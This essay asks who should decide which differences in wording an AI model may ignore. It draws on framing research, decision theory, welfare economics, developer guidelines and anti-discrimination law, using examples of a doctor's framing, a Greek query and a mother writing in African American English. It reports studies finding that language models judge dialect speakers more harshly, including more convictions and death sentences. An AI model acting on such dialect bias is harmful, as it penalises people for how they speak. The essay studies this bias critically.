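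A better measure of how similar two descriptions are would not avoid the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues considered a measure that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels. They proved that building such a measure is as hard as labeling the inputs correctly, because anyone who had it could label a new input by finding the nearest labeled example. By the same reasoning, a formula that always identified harmless rewordings would already contain most of what a model needs to answer correctly.

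Even complete knowledge of the speaker would not be enough to decide which differences in wording a model should ignore, because some informative differences still ought not to count. For example, a statistician could measure how well patients' spelling predicts missed appointments, but that would not show whether a clinic may use spelling to predict them.

Researchers who test moral judgment have to decide which details should matter before they can score anything. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check 30 altered dilemmas, and the experts almost always agreed that the added details were irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a similar manual review but cautions that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context, so the review can't guarantee that the distractors are irrelevant. A test that penalises a model for responding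 to a patient's spelling likewise depends on someone's judgment that spelling should not matter.

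## Who decides which differences in wording should not matter

Whether a difference in wording predicts something is a separate question from whether anyone may act on it. If a doctor tells a patient that "85% survive" a new treatment rather than that "15% die", the choice could be evidence of how well the old treatment works. If a user asks an assistant for the ambulance number in Greek rather than English, the language could be evidence of where the user lives. A mother might ask a clinic's booking assistant for an appointment in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Americans look down on, rather than in the standard English taught in schools. Her dialect could perhaps be evidence of how often patients who write like her miss appointments. Few people would mind if the patient drew a conclusion from the doctor's wording, or if the assistant used the user's language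 to guess where they live. Many would mind if the booking assistant used patients' dialects to decide who waits longest.

### The person making the choice

After years of dispute over whether their frames were equivalent, Kahneman and Tversky let the people they studied decide. In a preface from 2000, which McKenzie and colleagues quote, Kahneman wrote that decision makers should look carefully at both versions of a problem and determine "whether the differences between them are sufficiently consequential to justify different choices". People who chose differently in the two versions, but decide that the differences don't justify doing so, are incoherent by their own standard.

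This works well for the patient. If she considers both sentences and concludes that the doctor's wording told her something about the old treatment, she is not being incoherent. If she then learns that a printer assigned the leaflets at random, she will probably want to give the same answer to both. It also works for a user living in Athens, who would want the Greek ambulance number whichever language she used.

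Kahneman's rule works badly for the mother because she isn't the one choosing. A clerk who orders the waiting list could reflect for a week, decide that dialect matters, and apply that view consistently. The rule tests whether the clerk is coherent, which isn't what the mother is complaining about.

Borie and Jullien (2020) turned a similar idea into a formal theory in which the decision maker's perspective, not the theorist's, determines which described options are equivalent. Karayer (2024), in *Framing and Rationality*, objects that without further restrictions this could justify any choice. The same problem arose when Maurice split "home" into two options.

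### What people say when asked

Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who saw their own conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but gave no figures. Frisch (1989) provided some in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*. She gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, spaced apart, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same. In the problem about lives saved and lives lost, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% thought the two situations should be treated differently.

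For other pairs, most students thought the difference should matter. One pair asked how often they would play tennis over the next six months with a painful elbow. Most said they would play more if they had paid $300 to join a club, and most thought the payment ought to make a difference. Economists usually call that a mistake, since the money is gone whether or not they play. But the two versions differ in whether the student has paid, not only in wording, so the answers show that people reject a piece of economic theory and provide little evidence about pure redescription.

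Frisch's later work weakened the result for the problem about lives saved and lost. McKenzie and colleagues report that some people in her 1993 experiments changed their answers to that problem with the frame. Of those people, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the versions should be treated the same.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether arguments would change people's views. In one experiment, participants read that a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, with a pie chart to make the equivalence obvious. They also read an argument that the wording should make no difference, an argument that it leaks the doctor's opinion, both, or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments had no significant effect.

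Their version of the Asian disease problem gave a similar result, although it has no obvious counterpart to the doctor's hint. About a fifth of participants changed their choice with the frame. These participants rated answering differently at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), while the rest rated it at 0.1. Arguments for and against invariance again persuaded almost nobody. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and so describe the people who followed the arguments best.

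People appear to value consistency much more in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). Participants first decided whether to let a rule determine some of their choices. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time, and deliberately absurd opposites of those rules only about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

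Description invariance was not among the six rules, so this doesn't directly contradict McKenzie and colleagues. The finding is also narrower than the averages suggest. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that people were reliably more willing to correct violations of the real rule than violations of its absurd opposite for only two of the six: transitivity, and the rule that taking away an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other rules are too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

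Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran the closest test of redescription in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments and described the same pair in different ways, for instance as a two-stage gamble or as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. Students whose choices conflicted then saw both versions on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. Among the 237 who came back for a second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

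Students might have revised their answers to please the experimenters. To measure this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked about pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't simply changing whatever they were shown. They could still have guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency. One kind of inconsistency, about whether a choice should depend on what might have happened instead, didn't decrease at all, so students seem to have meant those choices.

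The studies conflict less than they first appear to. The retirement problems gave students every probability and payout, and no speaker had chosen the words, so students had nothing to infer from the presentation. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the doctor could have used different words, so the patient could infer something from the choice. People seem to want consistent answers when only the arithmetic has been rearranged, but to doubt that consistency is right when someone chose the words or when the problem brings their values into conflict. This supports asking people case by case, but it doesn't justify a developer in assuming that users want every rewording ignored.

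It is also unclear how much to explain to people before asking for their verdict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people intend their violations of axioms, and notes that all of them involve some "education" or "preaching". A person who agrees with a principle after a lesson may have understood it or deferred to the teacher.

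The difficulty is worse with an AI system. A developer could show a model both descriptions of the treatment and ask whether the difference should matter. But training on thousands of reworded questions with unchanged answers may well lead the model to say no, and training on conversations in which doctors hint may lead it to say yes. People's considered views have causes too, but nobody shapes those views in order to cite them later. The model also has nothing at stake in the treatment.

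Patients decide which differences in wording should not matter, so the developer should ask them. A study could use Benjamin and colleagues' method by showing patients the advice the model gives after each leaflet, telling them who chose the leaflet, and asking whether it makes sense for the advice to differ. It could include some pairs with identical advice to measure how many patients object to anything they are asked about.

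### Whether the difference gives a reason

John Broome answers Maurice by appealing to reasons instead of anyone's say-so, and Mamou sets out two versions of this answer. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Staying home when the alternative was Rome and staying home when the alternative was the mountains would then be the same outcome, unless looking cowardly is a good enough reason to tell them apart. Under the second, these can count as different outcomes, but Maurice must be indifferent between them if the difference gives him no reason to prefer either.

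Broome treats these as alternative solutions to the same problem, and in a theory of preference the choice between them may not matter much. It does matter in a computer program, because the first corresponds to giving two messages the same label before any further processing, while the second corresponds to keeping them separate and requiring a particular decision to be the same for both.

The mother's message shows why the second is safer. In African American English, "my son be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, while "my son coughing" means that he is coughing now. A program that first rewrites both as "my son is coughing" loses the difference between a long-standing cough and a new one, which a nurse would want to know. The assistant has to use the dialect's grammar to understand the mother, then ignore her dialect when it places her in the queue. It can't use that grammar if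 the program has already merged the two wordings.

Followers of David Hume reject both of Broome's rules. Hume held that no preference is unreasonable on its own, however strange, unless it rests on a false belief. Modern Humeans add only that preferences should be consistent with each other. Broome's rules go further by forbidding particular preferences, and Broome accepts that a Humean can't let rationality "deny a person the right to prefer anything to anything else". He concludes that Humeans must accept a theory that permits every pattern of choice.

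James Dreier offered the Humean a solution that relies only on Maurice's own attitudes. Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying home with no cowardice involved, as if the alternative had been Rome. If he would rather stay home, he cares about the circumstances in which he stays home and is entitled to count them. If he has no such preference, his circle of choices was just confused.

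Mamou responds with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing more than home and the city more than skiing, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick whenever she knows she could have stayed home. Her circular preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test because nothing about staying home rather than skiing bothers her. Dreier could extend the test to every pair of options, but then people would have to consult their feelings about many impossible choices before calling themselves rational.

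Dreier's test has a bigger defect for our purposes. A clerk who sincerely minds how patients speak would pass it, as he would any standard based only on the chooser's attitudes. He would fail Broome's standard, provided that disliking a dialect is no reason to make a sick child wait.

Critics call the rule circular because of that proviso. To tell whether two outcomes are the same, we have to know whether a preference between them would be rational, but we needed to know whether they were the same in order to judge that preference. The charge is fair against anyone who hopes to derive a complete account of rationality from the axioms alone. It is less of a problem for a developer, who can take reasons from medicine, ethics or what patients say. Mamou thinks decision theory needs a separate theory of which representations of a problem are legitimate, and he leaves that theory for others to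 write.

The same point applies to Sarah Fisher's revised principle of invariance (2024), which Karayer sets out. Under this principle, people should judge a thing the same way under every description unless they don't know that the descriptions refer to the same thing, or don't know that the surrounding circumstances are the same. Even then, the possible difference has to be one that "would justify different evaluations". The second exception covers the patient, who doesn't know how well the old treatment works. Karayer objects that the principle still excuses hearers who misread the speaker or whom the speaker has manipulated, since they too believe that the circumstances may differ.

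A rule about reasons requires more work from a developer than a rule about consistency, because someone has to state the reason. Reasons such as "doctors tend to mention survivors when survival is high" and "most people who write in Greek live in Greece" can be checked and disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes a framework by Dietrich and List that would help to record such reasons. It represents each option as a bundle of properties, some belonging to the option and some to the context of choice. The theorist can restrict which properties count as legitimate reasons, but those restrictions have to come from outside the framework.

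### An outside evaluator

Economists who advise governments face a version of this problem. They normally infer what is good for people from what people choose, but this method fails when the same people choose differently under different frames. Their definitions of a frame leave an observer to decide which differences should not matter. Dalton and Ghosal quote two of these definitions. Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as "observable information that is irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but affects choice anyway. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary condition" for a feature of the setting that may affect behaviour but that a social planner doesn't treat as relevant.

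Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, show how much an observer can still conclude given a list of such conditions. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. Suppose a patient ranks the new treatment first, the old one second and no treatment last after reading the "survive" leaflet, but swaps the two treatments after reading the "die" leaflet. Both treatments are unambiguously better for her than no treatment, but her choices don't show which of the two is better.

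This method is attractive because it never overrules a choice the person makes consistently. But each extra frame can only remove comparisons. If a third leaflet, full of frightening photographs, makes the patient refuse all treatment, no option is unambiguously better than any other. The evaluator can restore the earlier result by excluding the third leaflet, but needs a reason other than the patient's choices.

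The method also depends on the evaluator sorting the conditions correctly. If a knowledgeable doctor picks the leaflet, a patient who follows it wants whichever treatment is better, and her choice changes with the leaflet because the evidence changes. An evaluator who treats the leaflet as an ancillary condition will mistake this good use of evidence for a lack of clear preference. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, point out that their framework applies wherever one draws the line between the options and the conditions, which makes it flexible but also means it can't determine where that line should go.

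Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, infer preferences from the people whose choices don't depend on the frame. Suppose leaflets are assigned at random, and 70% of patients choose the new treatment after one leaflet and 40% after the other. If no patient reacts in the opposite direction, 40% would choose it after either leaflet, 30% would refuse it after either, and 30% would choose it only after the first. Among the patients who choose consistently, 57% want the new treatment.

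Goldin and Reck stress that assuming the same for everyone else requires knowing how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame. The patients swayed by the frame may be those with the least medical knowledge, or those with no settled preference, and either group could differ from the rest. A clinic that must print some leaflet could reasonably lean towards the consistent patients' choice, as long as it doesn't claim that the others really want this.

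An evaluator would have little to decide about the question in Greek once the user has said where she lives. In the mother's case, the decision depends on who the evaluator is. A public health authority might declare dialect irrelevant to the queue, but a company that loses money on missed appointments might not. The definition of a social planner allows a company to appoint itself to the role.

### The developer

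In practice, developers make most of these decisions and publish some of them. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a model should look past the literal wording of a request to what the user is trying to do. The Model Spec's guidance on fairness, which is close to Broome's second rule, is that the same considerations should apply to cases that differ only in demographic details, though the answers may differ because of cultural context.

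Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too loosely. For example, if a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English and a customer writes in French, the business may have wanted English specifically, or it may have wanted formality and not thought about French speakers. Claude might therefore answer formally in both languages. The constitution also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. It warns against guessing a user's age from weak or indirect signs.

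Both documents treat wording as evidence of what a user means, but limit what a model should conclude about the user as a person. That would allow the ambulance assistant to start from Greece, but would count against using the mother's dialect to rank her. Neither document gives a rule for the doctor's frame. Looking for the intention behind "85% survive" is a useful start, but the model still has to work out whether the doctor was hinting and whether to believe him.

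General principles also leave the most consequential decisions to the people who apply them. An engineer who pairs two sentences for invariance training is deciding that the difference between them doesn't matter. If the training data pairs "85% survive" with "15% die", the model may learn to ignore framing, whatever the published principles recommend. A developer could publish a sample of these pairs, along with the kinds of difference that reviewers decided to leave out. Outsiders could then object to specific decisions, which is hard to do with a principle that everyone accepts.

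Developers also have a stake in this decision. A model that gives the same answer to every wording costs less to test and is easier to defend, while one that tailors its answers may keep users coming back. These benefits to developers are not relevant to whether a particular patient should give weight to her doctor's choice of words.

### The people who speak that way

Speakers of a dialect can tell when a rewording changes the meaning, but a developer may not be able to. A team without anyone who grew up with African American English could easily list "my son be coughing" and "my son is coughing" as harmless rewordings in an effort to be fair.

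Speakers can also report what it is like to receive a different answer. A reply that imitates a user's dialect might seem friendly to one person and mocking to another. A survey of how the dialect's average speaker reacts won't show how a particular user will, so a model would do better to understand the dialect, answer in plain language, and change its style if the user asks.

Members of a community can also disagree. Even the medical professionals in the survey by Bui and colleagues did. A developer who consults one association of Greek speakers, or one panel of doctors, has heard only one view. Consultation is more reliable for questions of meaning, on which speakers largely agree, than for whether the members of a group want different treatment.

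Individual users have a stronger claim to decide in their own case. A Greek speaker in Melbourne can tell the assistant to use Australian numbers, and her instruction should outweigh any statistic about Greek speakers. A patient can ask for the figures without her doctor's phrasing. But users have no authority over decisions that concern somebody else, so no patient can agree on the mother's behalf to let the clinic judge her by her grammar.

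### Cues that predict something but are barred

The law has long barred some uses of accurate information. In 2011, in the *Test-Achats* case, the European Union's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The court held that equal treatment of the sexes ruled out pricing by sex, and its ruling did not depend on the insurers' statistics being wrong. Young men, for example, do have more car accidents than young women.

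American employment law limits the use of some cues indirectly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a school diploma or a test score that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones unless the requirement was related to the job. Dialect is not itself a protected category, so someone who loses a job or a service because of it generally has to argue that it was used as a proxy for race or national origin, or that the practice harmed one group more than others. The rules differ between countries, and between jobs, housing and health care.

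This problem already occurs in language models. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made the models more polite about Black people when the prompt named them, but had done little to change how the models reacted to dialect.

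The newest of those models, GPT-4, is now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how a current model would decide. Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to one dialect or one kind of task. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to several varieties of English and found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the less standard ones. A 2025 study of German dialects, which Bui and Hofmann both worked on, also found bias against dialect speakers, but the models reacted more strongly when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the person's text was written in one. A developer who tests only one kind of prompt could miss the larger effect.

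None of these tests measures whether dialect predicts anything, and whether it does may not matter much for the mother's place in the queue. Suppose that 12% of patients who write in the dialect miss their appointments, compared with 8% of other patients. If the clinic gives 100 of their appointments to other patients, it can expect four fewer empty slots, but it will make 88 people wait who would have turned up.

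There is usually a better source for the same information. The clinic could look at each patient's own attendance record, or send a reminder. Once it has the record, the dialect probably adds little, so the clinic loses little if it is barred from using dialect.

But a bar can sometimes have serious drawbacks, and the people who impose it are then deciding that equal treatment matters more. A court or a legislature can make that decision openly and answer for it, while a clinic's software supplier has much less standing to do so.

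### Dividing the decision

When a coin toss picks the leaflet, all these judges agree, or easily could, that its wording should not matter. The wording gives a reflective patient no reason to prefer either treatment, so she would disregard it, and an evaluator can safely do the same. The judges also mostly agree that a stated country should override the language of a question. Their serious disagreements are about a doctor's well-informed hint, which a patient may want even though an evaluator may discard it, and about the dialect, which the law may forbid a consistent clerk to take into account.

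So it makes little sense for one party to decide which differences in wording matter. Researchers can measure what a difference predicts. Public rules can forbid certain uses of it, and users and developers cannot waive those rules. Within those limits, users should have the final say on their own circumstances and values. Developers should set and publish the defaults for everything a user hasn't specified. The three cases might then be decided as follows.

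| Wording | What it may affect | What it should not affect | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's "85% survive" | The estimate of how the new treatment compares with the old | The estimate, if chance picked the words | The patient, by asking for the figures alone |
| A question in Greek | The first guess at the user's country | That guess, once she has named a country, or assumptions about her values | The user |
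| A request in African American English | What the message means | Her place in the queue or the quality of the answer | Lawmakers and courts, advised by speakers of the dialect |

In each row, the same difference counts for one purpose but not for another, so a program that merges the descriptions at the start can't follow any of the rows. It has to keep the difference and control what it affects. This is harder than deleting the difference, because if the dialect remains available for understanding the mother's message, it can also affect the model's judgment of her.

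One safeguard is to have one component read the message and pass on the symptoms, including how long the cough has lasted, while another orders the queue without access to the mother's words. This protects her only if the first component interprets her message correctly and its summary includes no judgment of her. Testers can check both conditions with pairs of messages. Changing "be coughing" to "coughing" should change the recorded history of the cough, but putting the whole message into standard English, with the habit spelled out, should change neither the history nor her place in the queue.
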